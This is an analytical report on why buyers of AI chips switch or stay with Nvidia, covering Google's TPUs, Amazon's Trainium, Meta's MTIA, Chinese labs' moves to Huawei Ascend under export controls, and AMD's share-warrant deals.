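Native PyTorch support came 11 years after the first TPU, but the project that delivered it took about 16 months. Most of the delay probably reflects Google's priorities. Its own researchers used TensorFlow and JAX, and for years it offered TPUs to outsiders only through its own cloud. A company that depended on outside sales would have had to do this much sooner, before it had any revenue to fund the work.

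### Trainium and the Amazon documents

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for roughly $350 million. It introduced Inferentia, a chip for inference, in 2018 and Trainium, mainly for training, in 2020. Unlike Google, Amazon planned from the start to rent the chips to customers who already had software for Nvidia's GPUs.

The internal documents that named CUDA as an obstacle date from this period. Business Insider obtained them in 2024, and Entrepreneur's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* reprints its article. According to a document prepared in April 2024, the largest cloud customers used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in 2023, and Inferentia 2.7% as much. Amazon expected only modest adoption until its own software, Neuron, came closer to matching CUDA, according to one of the documents.

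The same documents contain other explanations. Meta, Netflix and other companies would not consider Trainium for training until Neuron supported a common method of splitting a model's weights across chips, which is a feature of PyTorch, not CUDA. Some customers also told Amazon that Inferentia was slower and less cost-efficient than Nvidia's GPUs, so their staying with Nvidia was not lock-in. An Amazon spokesperson replied that use of the chips was growing well and that matching CUDA wasn't necessarily Neuron's goal.

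The usage figures are therefore good evidence that Trainium had barely spread among Amazon's largest cloud customers, but much weaker evidence that CUDA was the reason, because the chip, its software and customers' habits all discouraged adoption.

Amazon then found one very large user, the AI company Anthropic, which agreed to train its next Claude model on a cluster of Trainium chips. Business Insider reported that Amazon's investment required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips, but two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the chip agreement was separate. If Business Insider is right, the deal is weak evidence that customers would choose Trainium freely.

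Anthropic also had unusually skilled programmers. When Amazon launched Trainium3 at the end of 2025, software could address its cores only singly or in pairs. SemiAnalysis reported that elite kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted this, but most researchers would rather program eight cores as one, which Amazon did not plan to support until mid-2026. A customer with enough experts could therefore get good results from the chip long before an ordinary customer could.

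Amazon deployed more than a million of its chips in 2025, according to slides from its cloud business, AWS (2026). The slides also mention a trial of Trainium3 by Uber and a $4 billion commitment by Pinterest that covers Trainium and Amazon's Graviton CPUs. Amazon trained its own Nova Pro model on a mixture of Trainium and Nvidia hardware, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*.

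### What TorchNeuron leaves to rewrite

Amazon responded to the software complaints with TorchNeuron, which connects Trainium directly to PyTorch. AWS (2025) announced a private test version in December 2025, and the public beta followed in October 2026, at almost the same time as TorchTPU. TorchNeuron uses an extension point that PyTorch reserves for new hardware, so the dispatcher's table gets entries for Trainium. A developer whose model uses only standard operators can often run it on Trainium by changing the device name from `cuda` to `neuron`.

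PyTorch support on Amazon's Trainium chips still has gaps. Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) describes an August run of PyTorch's own tests, in which about 69,000 of 154,000 results were skipped tests. About 30,000 of these did not apply, but Amazon had deliberately excluded the other 39,000, or 31% of the tests that did apply. About 22,000 of the exclusions involved operators with no native Trainium version. Frontier points out that the 31% isn't a failure rate for real models, since most models use a small part of PyTorch. The beta also limits support for mostly empty matrices, inputs whose size varies, and some forms of attention and low-precision arithmetic.

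To run them on Amazon's chips, developers must rewrite their CUDA kernels, and in many cases their Triton kernels, in Amazon's kernel language, NKI. The voice-AI company Cartesia ran a standard model with few changes to its PyTorch code, but was still writing NKI kernels for the layers that most affected speed.

The software is also changing quickly. In its release notes, AWS (2026) reports that its October version of the serving engine vLLM ran one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, up to 2.5 times as fast as the August version on the same chips. The October release also changed the default number format of two matrix kernels, which alters results without raising an error, so users have to check their models' output again. Amazon is also ending support for PyTorch/XLA on Trainium, so customers who used it will have to port their code a second time.

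### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta designed its MTIA chips for recommendation models, which then made up most of its inference work. Coburn, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* that the second version, MTIA 2i, cut the total cost of ownership (which includes purchase and running costs) by an average of 44% compared with GPUs on the models Meta had launched on it. The chip saves money by using 256 megabytes of fast on-chip memory and the cheap memory found in phones instead of the expensive high-bandwidth memory on large GPUs.

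Much of the saving depended on software. When engineers first tried one of Meta's most important advertising models on MTIA 2i in early 2024, it gave half as much performance per dollar as on GPUs. Eight months later it gave 1.8 times as much as on GPUs, after they had merged operations, chosen better kernels for each matrix size and changed the order in which the chip ran its jobs. They also rejected a proposed change to the model that would have overflowed the on-chip memory and cut throughput by 90%. Adding two layers that fitted in the memory improved the predictions about as much as that change would have.

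In the switching rule, *a* rose from 0.5 to 1.8 on the same chip. An outside customer who tested MTIA 2i for a month would have rejected it. Meta could continue because the model brought in a significant share of its advertising revenue, and because the company could split live traffic between MTIA and GPUs and compare the results before committing.

Owning the chip also helped Meta fix faults. It found that about 0.1% of the servers running certain models could lose contact with their chips under heavy load, and it solved the problem by changing the firmware, the chip's built-in software. Meta released 23 firmware updates across all its MTIA 2i servers in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs.

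The chip's cheap memory was too slow for large language models. At 16 bits each, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read them all for each new token. At 205 gigabytes a second, this takes 68 milliseconds, which is over Meta's limit of 60 milliseconds per token. Coburn and colleagues found that Llama2-7B missed the limit. The chip was designed before the boom in language models, and no compiler could have made its memory fast enough.

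Later versions of MTIA use high-bandwidth memory. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) says the company has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips and plans a new version about every six months, including two for 2027 designed mainly for generative AI. Developers write ordinary PyTorch, and Meta's AI agents now write many of the kernels. In August, Meta (2026) reported that an equivalent GPU cluster spent 3.9 times as long on communication as the MTIA 300, which trains recommendation models, when training one large model. That figure excludes time spent on arithmetic, so the overall speedup must have been smaller unless the arithmetic sped up as much.

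Microsoft started later, announcing its first Maia chip in November 2023 and Maia 200, designed for inference, in January 2026. It advertised 30% better performance per dollar for Maia 200 than for the newest hardware it already had, but didn't name that hardware. Like Meta, Microsoft supports PyTorch and Triton, and it still buys large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs.

### Who owns the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had over 66% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, leaving less than 34% for Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips, AMD's GPUs and the Chinese chips it tracks. It does not list Meta's MTIA or Microsoft's Maia among those chips, so the true share of cloud companies' own designs is somewhat higher. Most of the figures are estimates with considerable uncertainty, because companies seldom disclose how many chips they make.

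Although Nvidia is the leading chip maker, Google owned the most AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Google built that lead on its TPUs, which never depended on Nvidia's CUDA software.

Outside use of these chips is harder to measure. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, though it notes that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, planned to sell them to customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models partly on TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now has TPUs in its own buildings, and describes this as the first sale of TPUs to outside customers. These buyers have large engineering teams, so their choices are weak evidence of what a small company would do. Google keeps adding TPU models, with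 four new systems in a single year according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, November 2026).

### How much of the gain was Nvidia's profit?

Companies report modest gains for their newer chips. After several months of work with Amazon, the voice company Deepgram processed about 60% more audio per dollar on Trainium than on the GPUs it already used. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) repeats an analyst's estimate that a rack of Trainium3 chips costs about half as much to own as an Nvidia Blackwell rack of the same peak speed. The table converts such gains into years of progress at 35% a year.

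| Chip | Compared with | Reported gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | One K80 GPU | 15 times the speed | 9.1 |
| TPU v6e | Other AI chips sold in late 2025 | 2.7 times per dollar | 3.3 |
| Trainium3 | Nvidia's Blackwell | About 2 times per dollar | 2.3 |
| MTIA 2i | Meta's GPUs | 1.8 times per dollar | 1.9 |
| Trainium at Deepgram | Deepgram's existing GPUs | 1.6 times per dollar | 1.6 |
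| Maia 200 | Microsoft's newest other hardware | 1.3 times per dollar | 0.9 |

Only the first TPU comes close to a ten-year jump, and its figure compares its speed with that of an old GPU design. Most of the other figures come from companies with an interest in reporting a high number, and several compare the new chip with GPUs that may have been older.

Much of what remains may be Nvidia's profit. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue after paying production costs. A GPU sold at production cost would therefore give four times as much computing per dollar as it does at Nvidia's price, which is more than any of the newer chips achieved.

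The TPU v6e's 5.9-fold lead over the H100 in peak performance per dollar is calculated from what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If Google could have bought H100s at a quarter of the price, the TPU's lead would have been about 1.5-fold. The TPU also came out two years after the H100, and ordinary progress of 32% a year gives a 1.7-fold improvement in that time. Nvidia's profit margin and the TPU's later release are therefore together enough to explain the entire gap. This calculation is rough because Nvidia's margin differs between products. It also leaves out what Google spends on designing TPUs, so if anything it overstates their advantage.

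Energy use is a better test of the engineering than cost, because the price of a GPU includes Nvidia's profit. On nine of Meta's models, MTIA 2i gave 1.3 to 2.1 times as much performance per dollar as GPUs but only 0.8 to 1.2 times as much per watt, with an average of almost exactly 1. Coburn and colleagues attribute the difference to GPUs having been optimised for power for longer. Nvidia's margin doesn't account for all of Meta's savings, because Meta also used cheaper memory.

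Avoiding Nvidia's profit margin is worth as much to a buyer as an equal saving from better engineering, but a company can do it only once, and Nvidia can match the saving by lowering its prices. If every buyer could get GPUs at production cost tomorrow, the fourfold gain would equal 4.6 years of progress at 35% a year, so a ten-year jump would still need a much better device.

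## Chinese laboratories' forced move to domestic chips

Google and Amazon can keep running a program on Nvidia's GPUs whenever their own chips do not suit it. Chinese AI laboratories began to lose that option in October 2022, when the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions that the rules still allowed, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, but in October 2023 the government stopped those sales too.

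This makes China a useful test of switching costs. A company may stay with Nvidia to avoid the cost of porting or just because Nvidia's chip is better, and its orders look the same either way. Under export controls, a laboratory that cannot get Nvidia's GPUs must choose between a domestic chip and none, so it will pay the porting cost *F* even for hardware it would never have chosen freely.

The test is imperfect because some laboratories kept access to Nvidia's chips in data centres outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts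 of computing power from advanced US chips abroad (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

### Programming an Ascend chip

Huawei's Ascend chips are among the most mature alternatives to Nvidia's. Their software, CANN, includes a library of operators, a compiler and a counterpart to NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between chips. A separate package, torch_npu, fills in the Ascend entries in PyTorch's dispatcher.

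An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, one for operations on lists of numbers and one for controlling the program, while separate engines copy data between memories. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers use them. The programmer reserves space in on-chip memory, copies a piece of the data into it, does the calculation and copies the result out, using queues to make each unit wait for the one before it. Programming the Cell processor took similar work. Data in on-chip buffers must also line up in blocks of 32 bytes. For example, a row of 10,001 16-bit numbers takes up 20,002 bytes, which is not a multiple of 32, so the programmer has to add a padded copy with many settings.

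Few people outside Huawei have published Ascend kernels, and the documentation is thin. Gao, Pan and colleagues, all at Huawei, write in *CANN Bench* (2026) that new kinds of attention, expert routing and number formats keep adding operators faster than people can write kernels by hand.

### Serving models

Chinese laboratories moved inference to domestic chips first. According to a book on Ascend's rise, cited in a Cailian Press article (东方财富网, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练*, 2026), Huawei and DeepSeek set up and checked more than 3,000 Ascend chips in three days around the Chinese New Year of 2025 to serve DeepSeek-V3 and R1 from one of Huawei's data centres. Huawei had by then been selling AI chips for years, and the book does not report how efficiently the chips ran.

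An outside user had a much harder time in 2026. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s. One version graded other models' answers, and the other also accepted images. Yu used vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in that connects the serving engine vLLM to Huawei's chips, and had to patch it in twelve places.

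The weights of the version for images take up about 540 gigabytes, so they had to be spread over all 16 chips, but each of its attention layers could be split across only eight. Yu therefore put the first half of the layers on eight chips and the second half on the other eight. The plug-in's developers had never tested this arrangement, because their own setup kept all the layers together. At the boundary between the halves, the software merged several streams of numbers that should have stayed separate, so the model kept running but produced incorrect text.

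Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the models faster. Under sustained load the chips sometimes stopped with memory errors that were almost impossible to trace, so another program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time, and its total output fell with six or more. Both models eventually ran correctly, and the image model matched or beat a reference version on two standard tests.

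Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main difficulty is engineering. The evidence for the claim about hardware is weaker, because Yu did not run the same jobs on Nvidia's GPUs. Yu also tested unusually demanding models, on a single machine and with one line of the plug-in's releases. Later releases may have fixed some of the faults.

DeepSeek has done far better with a newer model and a newer chip. It serves V4.1 Flash to paying customers on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then received about 138 tokens a second. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed most of those tokens and stored the results, which shortens the wait. These speeds would satisfy most users, but they reveal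 little about cost, because DeepSeek did not give the output per chip, and a chip serving few users can answer each one quickly.

DeepSeek also published the code, which supports both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. Supporting both would make it easier for DeepSeek to return to Nvidia after having had to leave.

### Training them

Training is harder to move. It needs additional kernels for the backward pass, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. If each chip had a fault once every five years, a server with 16 chips would fail about three times a year. A training run on 6,000 chips would stop about every seven hours, because all the chips have to wait for the one that failed.

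| Reported | Job on Ascend chips | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Training Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 | Completed |
| August 2025 | Training DeepSeek's R2 | No figure | Failed, according to unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Further training of a Pangu model with 7 billion parameters | 8 | Completed |
| June 2026 | Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,000 | Completed |
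| November 2026 | Pretraining DeepSeek-V5 | No figure | Planned |

According to the Financial Times's sources, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run for R2, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software.

DeepSeek's later disclosures fit that account. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reproduces at length the company's statement of 30 September 2026. In it, DeepSeek said that it had first used Nvidia's chips to prove its approach to writing kernels in TileLang, and that TileLang kernels carried out most of the operators in V4's training. It announced the matching Ascend kernels only that day, five months after it released V4. Cailian Press also says that DeepSeek's models had mainly used Ascend for inference until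 then. V4's pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, therefore most likely ran on Nvidia's chips.

The post-training run of June 2026 went a step further. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the announcement to the government of Shenzhen. The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which required a working backward pass and reliable links among 1,000 chips. But post-training refines an already pretrained model and normally takes a small fraction of the computing that pretraining does. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chip makers as struggling with training.

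DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to industry sources quoted in a Chinese financial newspaper and cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Cailian Press writes that success would show for the first time that a top Chinese model can complete pretraining on domestic chips.

Huawei would presumably disagree, since it had trained Pangu a year and a half earlier. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1 in Huawei's own tests. Huawei had the advantage over DeepSeek of being able to simulate many possible designs and pick one that suited Ascend before it started training. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another Huawei training framework, meant to counter the common view that Ascend is unsuitable for training models that handle images as well as text.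 The largest MindVL model has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, so its training may have started from V3's weights.

Small jobs were easy to move even in 2025. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) lists three main changes for the run on eight chips: the researchers switched off PyTorch's compiler, which did not support the chips; kept the model whole instead of splitting it; and changed how it handled stored intermediate results. The model was one of Huawei's own, which probably helped.

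### The software DeepSeek built

DeepSeek's September release included an Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries for matrix multiplication, communication between chips, attention, selecting data and other routine operations. Each matches a component it had already published for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek says every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that performance in several key tests is close to the hardware's limit. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has credited both TileLang and coding agents with making AI software easier to build, according to 凤凰网.

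Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Their assessment is compatible with Yu's twelve patches because DeepSeek and Yu used the software in different circumstances. DeepSeek needs fast kernels for its own models and has Huawei's engineers to help, while Yu combined features that nobody had tested together.

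DeepSeek also designed its models to depend less on fast links between chips. In V4, a chip works on one group of experts while the data for the next group is still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that the larger V4 model needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second would therefore gain nothing from links faster than about 163 gigabytes a second. On Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with strong alternatives. DeepSeek at first published only the CUDA version.

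### Bad software, weak chips or too few of them?

Pangu's training used 30.0% of the chips' peak speed, while Zhao and colleagues measured about 39% for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s. If the difference were entirely due to software, it would have slowed Huawei's chips by about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the models differ, slow links also lower such figures, and V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which inflates its figure.

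The chips themselves are further behind. Huawei has announced a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the Ascend 950, while Nvidia's B200 reaches 4,500 trillion. A laboratory that wanted the peak speed of 10,000 B200s would need 45,000 Ascend 950s. If software wasted a quarter of their speed relative to Nvidia's, the laboratory would need roughly 60,000. Of the roughly 50,000 extra chips, 35,000 would make up for weaker hardware and about 15,000 for weaker software. For a team without expert kernel writers, software could easily account for the larger share.

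Buyers may also be unable to get that many chips. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory stacks meet their target specification, so Huawei sells many weaker variants. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited the service, and that it expected to cut prices sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume. The website that published 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* also carried a September headline about reported price rises of 20–50% within two months for some AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others. If poor software had made Ascends useless, Huawei would have had unsold chips and little reason to raise prices.

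Moonshot's expectations also suggest a shortage of computing power more than a software problem, though less clearly. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company's major releases, which usually come six months apart, could be a year or more apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. If training takes three of the six months and nothing else changes, a one-year gap would mean nine months of training, as if Moonshot had only a third of its former computing power. Porting mostly delays the first model on a new chip, so it is a less likely cause of a lasting change in the gap. But this forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a complete loss of access that may not happen.

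Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly for a reason unrelated to chips. US companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new computing rule could delay the release until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs like models about three to four times its size.

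### The same obstacles for a better device

A photonic or analog processor that clearly beat Nvidia's GPUs would at first share the immature software and small supply of Huawei's Ascend chips, but not their weak performance. About 20 months passed between DeepSeek's first large deployment on Ascend and its release of fast versions of all its training kernels. If Nvidia's price-performance improved by 35% a year, a 20-fold advantage would shrink to about 12-fold over a similar delay, so the new processor would still be far ahead when its software was ready.

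Twenty months may be too short an estimate for a device with different physics. DeepSeek could build on years of Huawei's work on CANN, and Ascend chips do ordinary digital arithmetic. Yu found the worst faults by comparing each layer's results with those of a trusted version, which is much harder if a device adds noise to every result. DeepSeek also had little choice, whereas buyers who can still get Nvidia's GPUs may wait for somebody else to write the software. But a device many times better would attract far more programmers than Ascend has.

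The supply of a new device might improve faster than Huawei's has. US controls on chip-making equipment hamper Huawei's production, but the maker of a new device could use the best factories in Taiwan. If the design needed a manufacturing process that no factory had yet mastered, though, the shortage could outlast the software problem.

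## Large buyers and the speed of adoption

Chinese laboratories switched chips because they had to, but American companies can still buy Nvidia's GPUs. How quickly American companies would adopt better hardware depends largely on five of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes roughly three quarters of Google's share to its own TPUs. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

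### Five owners and many tenants

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion, Alphabet's (Google's parent company) at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion. These sums include land, buildings and power equipment, and in Amazon's case warehouses, so the bill for chips is smaller, but porting costs are still small by comparison. A company that spends $50 billion a year on AI chips could pay $1 billion for porting, ten times the sum in the examples of the switching rule, and recover it within a year if the new chip saved 2% of that spending.

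Porting also costs less if the company runs only a few programs, as Google did on its first TPU.

But the companies that own the chips often rent them to others. Google, for example, splits its capacity among its own research, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. If Amazon buys a new chip, it still cannot make thousands of cloud customers rewrite their kernels for it. The argument that large buyers run only a few programs therefore applies to only part of the market, though that part is growing.

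Nvidia's accounts give a slightly different picture of concentration. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The rest came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and had nearly tripled in a year. These figures and the reported growth rates imply that the largest companies' share fell from about 69% to 56% over the year. Their importance as buyers may have fallen less than this suggests, because they also buy chips other than Nvidia's, and some of them rent capacity from the smaller clouds.

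### Orders for AMD and Cerebras

Several of these buyers, and the laboratories that rent from them, have placed large orders with Nvidia's competitors. They measure the orders by the electrical power the machines will draw, in gigawatts. All the AI computing in the world draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations (AMD, 2025). In February 2026, Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts, starting with an MI450-based GPU customised for its own programs (AMD, 2026). In July, Anthropic agreed to up to 2 gigawatts of Helios, AMD's new system, which connects 72 MI455X GPUs in one rack. Anthropic already used AMD's MI355X, and one of its engineers had ported a leading Claude model to that chip over a weekend by having Claude do the work. Anthropic also buys from many other suppliers.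 In *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, 李 lists chips and cloud services from Google, a contract worth nearly $45 billion with SpaceX and one worth $1.8 billion with the cloud company Akamai.

Cerebras, a US company, makes a less conventional chip, which is the size of a dinner plate and has a very large amount of fast on-chip memory. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028, reportedly for more than $10 billion. A month later, OpenAI released a fast coding model that ran on Cerebras's chips.

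| Buyer and supplier | Announced | Agreed | Running by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | First Helios racks |
| Meta and AMD | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | First Helios racks |
| Anthropic and AMD | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | First Helios racks, older MI355Xs |
| Microsoft and AMD | By July 2026 | Helios racks, no amount given | First Helios racks |
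| OpenAI and Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 megawatts | At least one model, amount undisclosed |

Most of this computing capacity has not been installed yet. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in early November that customers were running their latest models on their first Helios racks, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems. Anthropic's first gigawatt is due to start arriving in the first half of 2027. AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts that year, less than a quarter of the 14 gigawatts that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to.

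AMD's sales are also still small next to Nvidia's. Its data-centre revenue in the third quarter was $8.5 billion, and it did not expect AI chips to bring in more than ordinary server processors until the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Its AI revenue was therefore less than half of the total, which puts it below $4.3 billion, or about 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

### AMD pays its customers in shares

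AMD gave OpenAI and Meta a strong reason to sign by granting each a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent apiece. The shares become available in stages, the first with the first gigawatt and the rest as purchases approach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the last of which is $600, and the buyer must meet technical and commercial milestones.

At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion. Shan and colleagues calculate that this would refund OpenAI and Meta close to 105% of what they pay AMD, which implies a price of about $91 billion for 6 gigawatts, or $15 billion per gigawatt. The refund would be that large only if everything goes well. At $200 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, about 35% of the purchase price, and AMD would not have released all of them.

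A rebate on this scale can outweigh poor software. Suppose AMD's racks did only 60% as much useful work per dollar as Nvidia's at list price, and the buyer got half its money back in shares. AMD's racks would then do 20% more useful work per dollar than Nvidia's. The agreements are weak evidence that OpenAI and Meta consider AMD's systems better, but good evidence that a supplier can pay a large buyer to overcome lock-in. AMD could hardly negotiate such terms with thousands of small customers.

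The rebate lowers the buyer's bill without lowering the cost of making the computers. AMD's shareholders pay for it, since the warrant for OpenAI alone covers up to about 10% of the company, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Anthropic's agreement is closer to financing, because AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in exchange for shares. At $15 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion is about a sixth of the price of the 2 gigawatts.

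Warrants also create a new form of lock-in. A customer that has bought 3 gigawatts of hardware from AMD and then finds a better device gives up the remaining shares if it stops buying from AMD, so the maker of the new device must offer enough to make up for the lost shares.

### Nvidia takes in a rival design

Groq, a US start-up, competed with Nvidia by building inference chips that keep a model's weights in fast on-chip memory. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. In December 2025, Nvidia responded by licensing Groq's technology and hiring Ross and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. A few months later, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, which it builds into its own systems.

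The new Groq chip does only part of the work of generating a reply. In each layer of a language model, attention needs a lot of memory for the KV cache, while the other large step, which includes the experts, needs only its weights. The GPUs can therefore keep computing attention, while the Groq chips store the experts' weights and multiply by them very quickly. Customers don't have to replace their GPUs or most of their software.

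AMD is taking a similar approach. It has a deal with Cerebras to process prompts on one company's chips and generate replies on the other's, and it has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes specialised chips for fast inference.

A much better device could reach the market in the same way. If Nvidia bought its maker, the device would immediately gain Nvidia's engineers, factory orders and customers, and might spread far faster than as a rival product. But Nvidia would set the price. If the device could do ten times as much computing per dollar as a GPU, Nvidia could price it to do only twice as much until a competitor forced the price down.

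### How quickly new purchases change the total

Old chips do little to delay a switch to new hardware while sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, if this year's sales are 1 unit, last year's were 0.4, the previous year's were 0.16, and so on, for a total of 1.67 units. This year's sales are therefore 60% of all the computing power ever sold, last year's are 24%, and all earlier sales are only 16%.

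The share of spending that goes to a new device matters much more. In the table, the device has ten times the price-performance of everything else, it does not change total spending, and everyone keeps their old chips.

| Share of a year's spending | Average computing per dollar bought | Device's share of the computing bought | Total capacity after a year, compared with no new device | Years of progress at 35% a year |
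|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 times | 34% | 1.3 times | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 53% | 1.5 times | 2.1 |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 91% | 3.7 times | 5.7 |
| 100% | 10 times | 100% | 6.4 times | 7.7 |

At 5% of spending, the device already supplies a third of the year's new computing, but average computing per dollar improves by little more than it does in a normal year. Even if the device took the whole market, its tenfold advantage would amount to less than ten years of normal progress.

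One company responsible for a tenth of all spending could provide the 5% by putting half of its spending into the new device. To reach 50%, the five largest owners of computing would each have to move about 70% of their spending to the device, if they buy the same share of computing as they own.

The maker also has to produce the devices. At the rate of autumn 2026, five percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue is over $21 billion a year. AMD, which has made data-centre GPUs for many years, was selling AI chips at a rate of less than $17 billion a year.

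Old chips will matter more if growth slows. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old would make up a third of the total. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth has been slowing since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. Capital spending on AI is already close to a trillion dollars a year.

### Factories, memory and cables

A processor for large models usually needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. In 2025, HBM and packaging limited the production of AI chips more than the processors themselves did, according to another of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AMD still had more demand than supply in November 2026, and said it was working to get more wafers, packaging materials, HBM and packaging. It is investing over $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry, partly to expand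 packaging (Wccftech's *AMD Invests $10 Billion In Taiwan*). Shan and colleagues believe that tight memory supply also made AMD drop the MI455X's second, slower tier of memory, which would have held up to a terabyte per GPU.

Nvidia has reserved much of the supply in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The products it sold in that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at that rate, or less than two if sales keep doubling every year. This comparison is rough because the commitments may cover things other than production. A newcomer that needs HBM and advanced packaging would have to outbid Nvidia for whatever is left, or pay for new factories and wait. A device that works without them, as Groq's chips do, would avoid this constraint.

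Buyers can adopt hardware quickly if a supplier arranged production long in advance. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But Google had been building TPUs for over a decade by then.

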